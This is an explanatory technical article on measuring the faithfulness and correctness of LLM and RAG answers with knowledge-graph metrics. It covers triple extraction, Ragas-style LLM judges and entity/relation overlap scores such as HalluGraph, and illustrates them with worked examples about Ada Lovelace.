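# Measuring the Correctness and Faithfulness of LLM Answers with Knowledge Graphs

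## What is measured, and how an answer becomes a graph

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Knowledge-graph metrics are one way to look for such errors automatically. They turn an answer into a graph, a set of entities (people, places, dates) joined by relations such as "born in", and score the answer by how well the parts of that graph match another text or are supported by it. Much of the work concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches text relevant to a question and gives it to an LLM, which writes the answer.

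Judging a RAG answer can involve four texts: the question, the context (the retrieved text that the answer should be based on), the answer, and a reference answer that someone has accepted as correct. *ragR* (2026), an R package for building and evaluating RAG systems, logs all four. The reference answer is often missing because someone has to write one for every test question.

Suppose someone asks where Ada Lovelace was born and who her father was. The system retrieves this context: "Ada Lovelace was born in London. Her father was Lord Byron." The reference answer gives the same two facts.

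### Faithfulness and correctness

An answer is faithful if the context supports its content, whether or not that content is true. It is correct if its content is true, which these metrics measure as agreement with the reference answer.

An answer can be correct or faithful without being both. If the system replies that Lovelace was born in London in 1815, the year is correct, but nothing in the context supports it. If the retriever had instead returned a web page that wrongly gave Paris as her birthplace, an LLM that copied "Paris" would have given a faithful but incorrect answer. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) separates the two measures for this reason.

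Developers use the two scores together to diagnose problems. According to Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, the documentation of a commercial tool for tuning RAG systems, high faithfulness with low correctness means that the answer follows the context but the context lacks the best answer. Low faithfulness with high correctness means that the LLM is drawing on its training data. This is a sensible first guess, but low correctness can also have more mundane causes, such as extra detail in the answer. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the country of Einstein's birth. An LLM may answer "Germany" and add the country's population. Even if the addition is true, a strict comparison marks it down because it is not in the reference answer. The year 1815 in the Lovelace example would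 be marked down for the same reason.

The vocabulary varies between papers. Neeman, El Mawass and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the evaluators* that the evaluation library Ragas uses "faithfulness" for what its competitor TruLens calls "groundedness". Many authors call a failure of faithfulness a "hallucination". Some also use "reference" for whatever text they check against, including the context.

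### Triples and graphs

A triple is one statement written as a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Ada Lovelace, born in, London). *GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines a knowledge graph as a collection of such triples, in which entities and relations are pieces of text. Each triple can be drawn as an arrow from head to tail, labelled with the relation. Triples that share an entity meet at that entity, which connects the separate statements into a graph.

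The context about Lovelace yields two triples:

- (Ada Lovelace, born in, London)
- (Lord Byron, father of, Ada Lovelace)

To get the second one, the extractor (the model or program that turns text into triples) has to link "Her" to Ada Lovelace. Sansford and colleagues include an example of this in their extractor's prompt. The example is a short text about a basketball player, Amanda Jackson. Its second sentence begins with "She", but the sample output repeats her full name in every triple.

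The same procedure produces an answer graph, a context graph, a reference graph and, if the metric needs it, a question graph. The question graph is small here because the question contains neither the city nor the father.

Now take five possible answers.

| Answer | Text | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ada Lovelace was born in London. Her father was Lord Byron. | (Ada Lovelace, born in, London); (Lord Byron, father of, Ada Lovelace) |
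| B | Ada Lovelace was born in Paris. Her father was Lord Byron. | (Ada Lovelace, born in, Paris); (Lord Byron, father of, Ada Lovelace) |
| C | Ada Lovelace was born in London. She was the father of Lord Byron. | (Ada Lovelace, born in, London); (Ada Lovelace, father of, Lord Byron) |
| D | Ada Lovelace was not born in London. | (Ada Lovelace, not born in, London) |
| E | Grace Hopper was born in London. | (Grace Hopper, born in, London) |

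Only A is correct. B contains an entity, Paris, that doesn't occur in the context. C is harder to catch because all its entities and relation labels also occur in the context graph, and only the direction of one arrow is wrong. A single negating word makes D wrong. A triple has no separate slot for "not", so the relation label has to include it, and if an extractor drops it, D looks like half of A. E shares a relation and a city with the context but is about a different person, the American computer scientist Grace Hopper, so the context neither supports nor contradicts it.

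### How an LLM judge scores an answer

The usual alternative to a graph metric is an LLM judge, an LLM that reads the texts and decides whether an answer, or a claim in it, is right. The best-known example in RAG evaluation is *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which is designed for developers who have no reference answers. Its faithfulness score takes three steps to compute.

1. A prompt gives the LLM the question and the answer and tells it to write one or more short statements from each sentence of the answer.
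2. Another prompt gives the LLM the context and the list of statements. For each statement the LLM writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, Yes or No, on whether the context supports it.
3. The score is F = V / S, where S is the number of statements and V the number with a Yes.

If the judge makes no mistakes, answer A scores 2/2 = 1, B and C score 1/2, and D and E score 0. The example in *Faithfulness*, part of the current Ragas documentation, is scored the same way. Einstein's birth date is 14 March 1879 in the context, but the answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March. The context supports the birthplace but not the date, so the answer scores 1/2 = 0.5.

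The score depends on how the LLM splits the answer into statements. If it kept B whole, as "Ada Lovelace, daughter of Lord Byron, was born in Paris", the score would be 0 out of 1 rather than 1 out of 2. The formula may also give zero divided by zero for an answer with no claims, such as "I don't know", which Neeman and colleagues discuss. Graph metrics have the same two problems, with triples in place of statements.

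For correctness, Ragas needs a reference answer and uses three standard quantities. The formulas in Ragas' *Factual Correctness* start from counts of claims. TP is the number of claims in the answer that are also in the reference answer, FP the number in the answer only, and FN the number in the reference answer only. Then:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer confirms
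- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the reference answer's claims that the answer contains
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high

An answer containing only Lovelace's birthplace would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Answer B has one claim in each of the three counts, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The choice of measure depends on whether extra claims should lower the score. Ispas and colleagues use recall, which does not penalize an answer for including the population of Germany, and describe F1 as the harsher version. Ragas uses F1 by default and lets the user choose how finely to split sentences into claims.

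Ragas' *Answer Correctness* score is a weighted average of this F1 and an embedding similarity. An embedding model turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts close in meaning get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors u and v, given by u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 1 mean the texts are close in meaning.

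An answer can be "close in meaning" to the correct one and still contain a serious error. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence in which the tennis player Renzo Furlan beats Thomas Johansson in a final with one in which Johansson beats Furlan by the same score. One embedding model gave the pair a similarity of 0.99 and another gave it 0.94. Answer C contains the same kind of reversal, so mixing in embedding similarity will probably raise its score.

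Ragas also has scores that measure something other than whether the answer is true, such as *Answer Relevancy*. An LLM reads the answer and generates questions that the answer might be responding to, three by default. The score is the average embedding similarity between these questions and the real one. B should score about as high as A, since both address what the user asked.

Separate scores measure the retriever. In Ragas, *Context Recall* is the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved context supports, and *Context Entities Recall* is the share of the reference answer's entities that appear in that context. The second score is close to a graph metric, but it counts only entities, not the relations between them.

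### How researchers test a metric

A faithfulness score is useful only if it agrees with what careful people would conclude. Es and colleagues tested the Ragas score on questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the relevant passage and once without it, and two annotators chose the more faithful answer. Ragas gave that answer the higher score in 95% of cases, while plain 0-to-10 ratings from ChatGPT matched the annotators' choice in 72%. This is a coarse test because an answer written without the passage may go wrong in many places, so the result does not show that Ragas would catch one wrong city in an otherwise faithful answer.

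Other researchers label answers as good or bad and report the AUC, the chance that a metric scores a random good answer above a random bad one. A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the Lovelace example, suppose A is the good answer and the other four are bad. A scores 1 and the others score 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the AUC is 1. If the judge overlooked the reversal in C and gave it full marks, A would tie with C. A tie counts as half, so the AUC would fall to 3.5/4, or about 0.88.

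Unlike AUC, balanced accuracy needs a cut-off between good and bad scores. It is the average of the accuracy on good answers and the accuracy on bad ones. This prevents a metric from scoring well on an unbalanced test set just by giving every answer the more common label. Four of the five Lovelace answers are bad, so a metric that rejected all five would have an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

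When people rate the answers, researchers compute a correlation between the ratings and the metric's scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation of the kind it measures. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the ratings and scores follow a straight line. Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order of the answers by rating with their order by score.

These statistics can rank the same metrics differently. Ispas and colleagues compared an LLM judge built on a small open model, Llama 3 8B, with a simple word-overlap measure on 396 answers that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Word overlap had the higher Spearman correlation with the labels, 0.57 against 0.44. But when they computed F1 at cut-offs from 0 to 1 and averaged the results, the LLM judge scored higher, 0.91 against 0.89. So a correlation from one paper and an AUC from another cannot be used to rank two metrics.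 Human labels can also contain errors. Ispas and colleagues had to correct theirs before the comparison because annotators had marked some answers correct whose content was completely different from the reference answer.

### What a graph metric replaces

The arguments for an alternative to LLM judges are that their verdicts can be unstable or biased, that they are expensive, and that they don't show which part of an answer is at fault. *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework* (Dong, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers. Neeman and colleagues computed Ragas faithfulness for identical answers with different LLMs as judge, on questions where retrieval had gone badly. The average ranged from 0% with Llama 3 to over 80% with Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because some judges, most often Llama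 3, failed to return their verdicts in the required format. Ispas and colleagues call commercial judges such as GPT-4 expensive and not very transparent. However, building graphs also takes computation, and Dong and colleagues name it as the bottleneck of their own method. The criticism that judges don't show where the fault lies applies best to those that return only a single rating, and less to Ragas, which produces a verdict for each statement.

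Graph metrics put one of four kinds of scoring in place of the judge's verdict:

- Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, count the share of the answer's entities and relations that also occur in the context or the question.
- Dong and colleagues link two graphs wherever entity names have similar embeddings, then measure how much of one graph has a short path to the other or shares a cluster with it.
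- Arumugam and colleagues compare whole graphs, computing one similarity between the answer graph and the reference graph for correctness and another between the answer graph and the context graph for faithfulness.
- Sansford and colleagues, and likewise Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, check the answer's triples one at a time against the source text.

All five groups still use an LLM to extract triples. Noël and colleagues rely on one least, since they find entities with spaCy, a conventional language-processing library, and use a small LLM only for the relations. After extraction, counting entities, searching for paths and comparing graphs are ordinary computation, sometimes with an embedding model to decide whether two names match. Checking triples against text requires a model that can interpret text. Sansford and colleagues use an entailment model, a usually small model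 trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Hu and colleagues allow either an entailment model or a full LLM such as GPT-4. With GPT-4, the method again depends on an LLM judge, though it judges triples instead of sentences.

Ragas also lets users run its Yes-or-No step with a small classifier from the company Vectara, and Sansford and colleagues tested a version of Vectara's model for the same step in GraphEval. In this setup, both methods use an LLM to break the answer into pieces and a small model to check each piece against the context. They differ mainly in the form of the pieces, which are sentences in Ragas and triples in GraphEval.

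## Extracting entities and relations from text

A graph metric can only check the triples that the extractor produces. It misses any false claim that the extractor leaves out, and it often marks a true claim as false when the extractor garbles the triple.

### From a sentence to a triple

Suppose an LLM answers, "Ada Lovelace was born in London. The countess was Lord Byron's daughter." An extractor has to do four things with this text.

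1. Find the entities: Ada Lovelace, London, the countess and Lord Byron.
2. Work out which expressions refer to the same entity (coreference resolution). Here "the countess" is Ada Lovelace.
3. Find the relations, which gives (Ada Lovelace, born in, London) and (Ada Lovelace, daughter of, Lord Byron).
4. Normalize the labels, so that one thing has one name and one fact has one form.

Sansford and colleagues name only the first three as the main stages. The fourth matters a great deal for a metric, because a metric compares texts with different wording. The context graph for Lovelace contains (Lord Byron, father of, Ada Lovelace). The answer's triple expresses the same family tie with a different relation label and in the opposite direction, so a search for identical triples would find no support for the answer.

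*KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM for this last step. The program puts all labels in lower case and prompts the LLM to pick out one group of labels with the same meaning. A second call accepts or rejects the group, and the program repeats the process until it finds no more groups. One graph contained "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses", which Mo and colleagues wanted to treat as equivalent. They admit that the program still merges too much in some places and too little in others. In a metric, too much merging makes different claims match, and too little makes a supported claim look unsupported.

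### Parsers, schemas and prompts

Older extractors work from grammar. Stanford's OpenIE (open information extraction) is "open" because it needs no predefined list of relations. It first builds a dependency parse, a tree that shows which words in a sentence depend on which. A trained classifier traverses the tree and selects at each branch whether to split off a clause, go deeper or stop. The program turns the resulting short clauses into triples, each with a confidence score. When Mo and colleagues ran the system on whole articles, most of the entity labels were long, incoherent phrases, and empty words such as "it" and "are" were often among the best-connected entities.

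Grammar-based tools give the same output every time, but they handle varied wording and facts spread over several sentences poorly, according to *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026), a framework for locating faults in systems that retrieve from graphs. However, they are not always less accurate than LLMs. *KGCQual* (2026) scored both on a scale where lower is better. On the WebNLG dataset, the grammar-based tool ClausIE scored 0.22, ahead of GPT-4.0-mini (0.28), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.30) and Claude 3.7 (0.33). On another dataset, GPT-4.0-mini (0.24) was slightly ahead of ClausIE (0.25). MinIE, another grammar-based tool, came last on both datasets.

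Fixed-schema extractors start from a list of permitted relations, often with rules about which types of entity each relation can join. For example, *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) uses relations such as "reports_metric" and "has_value", and measures what share of the extracted triples conform to the list. A fixed list makes matching easy because the same relation always has the same label. But the extractor can't represent a claim whose relation is not on the list, and nobody can list in advance everything an LLM might write. *AutoOntic* (2026) still uses a schema but derives it from the texts.

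Most graph metrics simply prompt an LLM. The prompt that Sansford and colleagues published for GraphEval is typical. It tells the LLM to find the entities, resolve coreference and extract the relations, in that order, and to return a list of triples in Python code. Entities should be "basic and simple", like Wikipedia entries. Then come five tips:

- Include all the information in the text.
- Put exactly three strings in each triple, none of them empty.
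- Do not split related information across triples, because this could change the meaning.
- Match all brackets and quotation marks.
- Read each triple as a sentence, and discard it if it makes no sense.

In one of the four worked examples that follow, the sentence "Italy had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than China" becomes a single triple with Italy as the subject, China as the object, and all the words in between as the relation.

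Some of these requirements conflict, because simple entities are easy to match but including everything produces long ones. In the prompt's example, Disney's headquarters is the entity "Walt Disney Studios complex in Burbank, California", which would not exactly match "Burbank" in another text. The rule about discarding triples can also remove a false claim from the graph, since a garbled triple may be the only one that records it. Sansford and colleagues ran the prompt on Claude 2 at a temperature of 1, so the same answer may produce a different graph on another run.

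TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues instruct the LLM to work sentence by sentence and split a clause with several "and"s into several triples. Mo and colleagues use two calls, one to list the entities and one to find relations among them, because they found this kept the entities more consistent. *SocraticKG* (2026) adds a question-and-answer step before extraction. In the paper's example, this step recovers a causal link between bees and genetic diversity that the simpler pipelines missed.

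The worked examples in a prompt can cause errors. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues note that an LLM tends to produce too many relations like those in the examples and to miss facts that don't resemble them. Without examples, the LLM is more likely to invent facts and get the format wrong.

### How many triples are wrong, and how many are missing

For an extractor, precision is the share of its triples that are true to the text, and recall is the share of the text's claims that it captures. In 2024, Hu and colleagues had people check both on 30 samples. GPT-4 reached a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 92.2%, Claude 2 reached 97.4% and 94.5%, and the open model Mixtral reached 87.6% and 85.5%. These figures are dated, since all three models are several generations old. In the same study, training the small model Mistral 7B on 10,000 answers raised its recall from 68% to 85%, as judged automatically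 by GPT-4 Turbo. The trained model took 1.7 seconds per item, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4.

Newer models seldom produce a plainly wrong triple. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 6,014 triples that their research agent had extracted from web pages and found 2.4% of them anomalous. Of all the triples, 1.48% had a relation that was connected to the evidence but not directly stated there, 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted its direction or meaning. In one distorted triple, media misrepresentation worsens legal barriers for transgender people, but the evidence had the causation the other way round. The 2.4% does not measure recall, because it leaves out facts the agent missed, and the agent was looking only for material relevant to its research question.

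Where researchers do count omissions, the results are much worse. In *TripleGrader*, Lamichhane and Yue (2026) used the same prompt to have four LLMs, including ChatGPT-5.6-High and Gemini-3.1-Pro, extract triples from 15 passages of a code of ethics for software engineers and 40 biomedical passages. They then edited each model's triples to match an existing benchmark. They kept only 10% to 32% of the triples unchanged and corrected 53% to 71%, though partly just to follow the benchmark's naming conventions. They also had to add 11 to 29 missing triples per model, or 16% to 44% of the benchmark. Both sets are small and the passages are dense, so extraction from an ordinary chatbot answer would probably miss less. Still, these are recent models, and the gap between these results and the 2024 recall figures shows that recall depends heavily on the text and on what counts as a claim.

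The results also varied between runs at temperature 0, although that setting should make the output nearly constant. When Lamichhane and Yue repeated the extraction with the two open models, the second run reproduced between 34% and 97% of the triples.

*ArticleMiner* (2026) reports a similar problem in extracting values from scientific papers, where omissions made up 59% to 83% of GPT-4o's errors. On one dataset, open models had a precision of 79% to 88% but a recall of only 10% to 43%. Checking the output against a schema removes invalid entries but cannot restore facts the model missed. On two other datasets, however, most of ArticleMiner's own errors were unwanted extras rather than omissions.

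The most widely used test of omission is MINE (Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges), by Mo and colleagues. An LLM wrote the test's 100 articles, each about 1,000 words long, and the researchers checked 15 facts from each article by hand. The extractor being tested turns each article into a graph. For each fact, a program finds the entities whose embeddings are most similar to the fact's and collects everything within two relations of them. An LLM then judges whether the fact follows from this part of the graph alone. The score is the share of facts that pass. Mo and colleagues reported 66% for their own extractor, KGGen, 48% for Microsoft's GraphRAG and 30% for OpenIE.

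Later papers report much higher scores, but they disagree about the same extractors. *Wikontic* (2025), *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) and *AutoOntic* each introduce a system and compare it with earlier ones:

| Source of the scores | KGGen | Wikontic | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wikontic* | 44–73% | 84–86% | (Wikontic itself) |
| *PersonalAI 2.0* | 39% | 28% | 89% |
| *AutoOntic* | 82% | 83% | 86–88% |

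The new system scores highest in every comparison. In the first row, KGGen's score ranges from 44% to 73% when only the underlying LLM changes. Wikontic's fall from 86% to 28% is harder to explain and suggests that the test set-up matters as much as the extractor. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) reports about 71% for its own pipeline and about five points less for KGGen. So a MINE score is of little use unless the reader also knows which model, retrieval settings and judge were used.

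The test can also be too generous. One of the facts is "Decentralization provides users with more control over their funds in cryptocurrencies." In KGGen's graph, one triple recorded that cryptocurrencies are decentralized and another that they provide control over funds. The judge passed it, although neither triple records that the control comes from the decentralization. A system could also score well by copying long stretches of the article into the graph's labels. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) therefore adds a measure that penalizes such "lexical leakage". Even with a generous test, the best systems in the table fail on more than a tenth of the facts. Since the articles are long, this result is better evidence about context graphs than about the graph of a three-sentence answer.

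Weak extraction does less harm in some other uses of graphs. In *RAGU* (2026), two models extracted relations with F1 scores of only 0.35 and 0.24, yet the choice between them changed a question-answering system's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Weak extraction probably harms a metric more, because a metric should count every claim in the answer, whereas a question-answering system needs only enough evidence to reach the answer.

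### What a bare triple leaves out

A triple can be missing something even when the extractor has found the right entities and relation. There are six common kinds of loss:

- Time. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. It became true again in 2025.
- Negation. In an example from *LinearRAG* (2025), "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" becomes (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity).
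- Conditions. "The warranty covers water damage if the owner registers the phone" may become (warranty, covers, water damage).
- Quantities. The financial-reports paper takes the sentence "Net cash was SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn" and shows a triple with the value 27.2. Putting 27.5 in the triple would be a subtler error, because that number is in the text but, by the usual convention in such reports, belongs to an earlier period.
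- Hedging and obligation. "The drug may cause headaches" easily becomes (drug, causes, headaches). Lamichhane and Yue discuss a rule that engineers "shall maintain" integrity, where a triple with the relation "have" loses the obligation.
- Facts with more than two participants. Suppose Anna sold a house to Ben and a car to Carl. The triples (Anna, sold, house), (Anna, sold, car), (Anna, sold to, Ben) and (Anna, sold to, Carl) don't record who bought what. An answer that swaps the buyers yields the same four triples and would get full marks.

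The simplest fix is to use longer relation labels. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues tell the extractor to keep negation, adverbs and words such as "may" in the relation, and the GraphEval example about Italy keeps a quantity there. However, long labels rarely match. *Data Overdose?* (2025) describes the same problem within a single graph, where triples connect only if their entity labels are identical, so the graph often splits into separate clusters. Comparing embeddings instead of exact words avoids this, but "won" and "did not win" may then be similar enough to count as a match.

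Another fix is to add a qualifier, a detail attached to a triple. Wikidata, the public database behind many Wikipedia fact boxes, uses qualifiers for details such as the start and end dates of a term of office. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) warns that a search has to take qualifiers into account to return meaningful results. A metric likewise needs a rule for cases where the context gives dates and the answer doesn't, or where their dates differ. GraphEval doesn't need such a rule because it leaves out attached properties.

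For facts with several participants, an extractor can use an n-ary relation, which makes the event itself an entity. The sale of the house becomes (sale 1, seller, Anna), (sale 1, item, house) and (sale 1, buyer, Ben), and the sale of the car becomes three more triples. Swapping the buyers now changes two of the six triples. But the name "sale 1" occurs in neither text, so the program first has to match the sales in the answer to those in the context. Each sale also counts three times in the score, while a birthplace counts once.

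These matching problems mainly affect metrics that compare two graphs. A model that reads the context directly can interpret a long relation label.

### How extraction errors change a score

If the score is the share of the answer's triples that the context graph supports, Answer B should score 1/2, because its claim about Lovelace's father is correct but its claim that she was born in Paris is wrong. If the extractor misses the Paris triple, only the true claim is left and the score rises to 1. If it misses the father triple instead, the score falls to 0.

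If an extractor misses true and false claims equally often, the omissions roughly cancel out over many answers, so a RAG system's average score may be about right even though individual falsehoods go undetected. At a recall of 92.2%, which GPT-4 achieved in 2024, about one false claim in thirteen would never be scored. At the worst rate that Lamichhane and Yue found, more than four in ten would be missed. However, omissions are unlikely to be random. Conditions and rare relations are probably easier to miss than birthplaces, so errors in them would go undetected more often.

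A triple missing from the context graph can only lower this score. If the extractor overlooks Lovelace's birthplace in the context, answer A's score falls from 1 to 1/2, even though the context supports both of its claims. If the extractor missed 7.8% of the context's facts at random, and the context stated each fact once, a perfectly faithful answer would score about 0.92 on average. If it missed 44%, the average would be 0.56. GraphEval and RefChecker avoid this problem because they don't build a context graph.

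Invented triples can raise or lower the score. In the answer graph, an invented triple is a claim that isn't in the answer. The context usually won't support it, so a faithful answer scores lower. But if the extractor drops the "not" from answer D, "Ada Lovelace was not born in London", the invented triple matches the context and D scores 1 instead of 0. In the context graph, an invented triple can falsely support a claim. If the extractor reverses the relation between Byron and Lovelace there, answer C, in which Lovelace is the father, scores 1, while A loses half its score.

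Using the same extractor for both texts does not solve this. If the extractor always drops "not", two texts that deny a claim will still match, but a text that denies the claim will also match one that asserts it.

For correctness, the reference graph replaces the context graph. A missing reference triple lowers precision if the answer contains that fact, because the correct claim has no match. It can raise recall if the answer leaves the fact out, because the omission isn't counted.

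### Locating extraction errors

A low score does not show whether the error is in the answer or the extraction. Arumugam and colleagues examine the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. Their program removes matching triples from the answer and reference graphs, then sorts the rest into wrong relations, wrong entities, extra triples and missing triples. This shows where the graphs differ, but an extra triple could come from the LLM's answer or from the extractor misreading it.

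To tell these apart, someone has to look at the extraction itself. *XGraphRAG* (2025), a visual tool for systems that retrieve from graphs, lets a developer trace lost information back through the steps that merged and extracted it. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose numerical warning signs that need no correct graph for comparison, including these:

- Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the LLM gave to the n pieces of text (tokens) in a triple: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
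- Source coverage is the share of passages that yield at least one confident triple.
- Consistency compares repeated runs on the same text. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of triples found in both by the number found in either, and then averages over the pairs.
- Evidence attribution is the share of triples for which the extractor can point to a passage in the text.

All four measures can miss serious errors. A passage with five facts counts as covered once the extractor produces a single triple from it, and an extractor that drops every "not" can be perfectly consistent. Coverage and consistency should still be useful for finding omissions, which precision figures do not reveal. So far, TRIAGE is a theoretical framework with a small proof of concept that tests only its retrieval and answering measures.

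Its worked example shows a failed normalization. A user asks whether the director of *Inception* also directed *Interstellar*. The graph contains both films, but it lists "Chris Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan" as separate entities, so no path connects the films. Fixing this requires merging the two entities rather than extracting more text.

*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) makes it possible to check individual triples. Its extractor must quote the source text for the head, relation and tail of each triple. An ordinary program, not an LLM, then finds the exact position of each quotation in the source and requests a correction if it can't find one. The system answers questions by running a database query on the graph and records which triples the query used, so a user can trace an answer back to the quoted text.

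In a test on 400 questions, 311 answers had a complete trail of this kind. This figure is favourable because the LLM that built the graphs and queries had access to the expected answers. For one question, the graph contained a man's father and the father's birth date, but under two different identifiers, so the query found nothing. Another question asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* came from. The system correctly answered India, and the trail pointed to the exact location of the word "Indian" in the text, but the word described the film there, not the director.

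## Counting the answer's entities and relations found in the source

The simplest way to score an answer graph is to count how many of its entities and relations also occur in the source. If an answer names four entities and the source contains three of them, its entity score is 3/4. Relations work the same way, except that the program also needs a rule for when two relations are the same.

### Earlier overlap scores

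Researchers first used such counts to check machine-written summaries against the original document. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) defines precision-source as the number of named entities in the summary that have a match in the document, divided by the number of named entities in the summary. In one example, the summary was that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink less coffee than people in the UK. The article mentioned Italy and the Netherlands but not the UK, so the score is 2/3.

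Nan and colleagues use a lenient matching rule that counts a name as matched if any word in it, apart from words like "the", occurs in the document. "Obama" therefore matches "Barack Obama", but the rule would also accept "Lord Palmerston" as Ada Lovelace's father because the word "Lord" is in the context. They checked ten summaries by hand and found no matching errors, but that is too few to show how often such errors occur.

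A low score doesn't prove that anything is false, either. In one dataset of news articles, the reference summaries scored only 79%. The summary was often the article's own first sentence, and the source was the rest of the article, which did not always repeat the names in that sentence.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), in *SUMMAC*, tested a similar entity check on six datasets of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source. Its balanced accuracy was 56.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best method in the comparison, which applied an entailment model to pairs of sentences, reached 74.4%. The entity check processed about 55,900 documents a minute, against 433 for the best method. But an entity check can't detect errors that introduce no new name, such as a swapped subject and object.

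Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) had already compared whole triples in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*. They extracted triples from a generated summary and a reference summary, and kept the generated triples whose head entity and relation also occurred together in the reference. The score is the share of these whose tail entity also matched. If the reference gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1963 and the summary gives 1961, the score is 0, while a common measure of word overlap gives 0.83.

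The filter is meant to exclude claims that the reference can neither confirm nor refute, but it can also remove false ones. Answer C in the Lovelace example states that she is the father of Lord Byron. The reference has no triple with Lovelace as the head of "father of", so the filter would remove this reversed claim and C would receive full marks.

Goodrich and colleagues also showed that this kind of comparison works badly when relation labels can be any text. They swapped dates, places and people in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, which made many of the facts false. A comparison of OpenIE triples still gave the corrupted texts a score of 87%, while a classifier with a fixed list of relations gave them 59%. Both the expected score of 31% listed in the paper and the 69% implied by its definition of 31% as the share of facts corrupted are well below 87%.

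People then rated the accuracy of 30 summaries drawn from all of Wikipedia. The OpenIE score had a Spearman correlation of only 0.13 with their ratings. The best model with a fixed list of relations reached 0.45, barely ahead of a count of shared word pairs at 0.44.

### Entity grounding and relation preservation

HalluGraph, which Noël and colleagues designed for legal RAG systems, counts both entities and relations. It builds a context graph, a question graph and an answer graph, and computes two shares:

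- Entity grounding (EG) is the number of answer entities that match an entity in the context graph or the question graph, divided by the number of answer entities. Two entities match if they have the same type, such as "person", and the same text after normalization.
- Relation preservation (RP) is the number of answer relations that have a counterpart in the context graph or the question graph, divided by the number of answer relations. A counterpart must join the same two entities and have a compatible label.

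The combined score, which the paper calls the Composite Fidelity Index (CFI), is a weighted average:

CFI = α × EG + (1 − α) × RP

Noël and colleagues chose α by cross-validation, repeatedly tuning it on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. α was typically about 0.7, which gives CFI ≈ 0.7 × EG + 0.3 × RP.

EG and RP are both divided by the number of items in the answer, so a short answer doesn't score lower for leaving out most of a long contract. One of the paper's baselines instead divides the number of entities found in both texts by the number found in either. On a lease with 28 entities, a faithful answer that names only two of them would score 2/28, or 0.07, on that baseline, but its EG would be 1. For the same reason, EG and RP can't detect an incomplete answer.

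The entity matching is stricter than that of Nan and colleagues. It rejects "Lord Palmerston", but it may also reject "Byron" where the context has "Lord Byron". It also fails to match "Washington" if the software labels it as a person in one text and a place in the other. Comparing names by embedding similarity would be less strict, but it introduces other errors.

### Scoring the five Lovelace answers

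The context contains three entities, Ada Lovelace, London and Lord Byron, and two relations. With α = 0.7, the five answers score as follows.

| Answer | Error | EG | RP | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| B | Born in Paris | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.62 |
| C | Father of Lord Byron | 3/3 | 1/2 | 0.85 |
| D | Not born in London | 2/2 | 0/1 or 1/1 | 0.70 or 1.00 |
| E | Grace Hopper | 1/2 | 0/1 | 0.35 |

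B loses points twice for one error. Paris has no match in the source, so the relation that leads to Paris has no match either.

A role reversal alone, like the one in C, lowers the score by at most 0.3 because it leaves EG at 1. An answer consisting only of "Ada Lovelace was the father of Lord Byron" would score 0.7. In an answer with ten relations, one reversal lowers the score by 0.03. An extraction error can easily have a larger effect. If the extractor misses London in the context, the faithful answer A drops to an EG of 2/3 and an RP of 1/2, for a score of 0.62. C scores 0.85 with perfect extraction, so a cut-off low enough to accept A despite this error would also accept a reversal like C's.

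Errors of this kind matter in law. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) mentions a well-known example in which ChatGPT described a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, although she was in the majority. A retrieved text about the decision could easily name both Ginsburg and the case, so only RP could catch the error. Noël and colleagues give the example of a contract summary that swaps tenant and landlord in an obligation to pay, and argue that RP guards against it. It does, but RP has less than a third of the weight in the score. HalluGraph also lists each unsupported relation, so a lawyer who reads the list can find a reversal that hardly affects the score.

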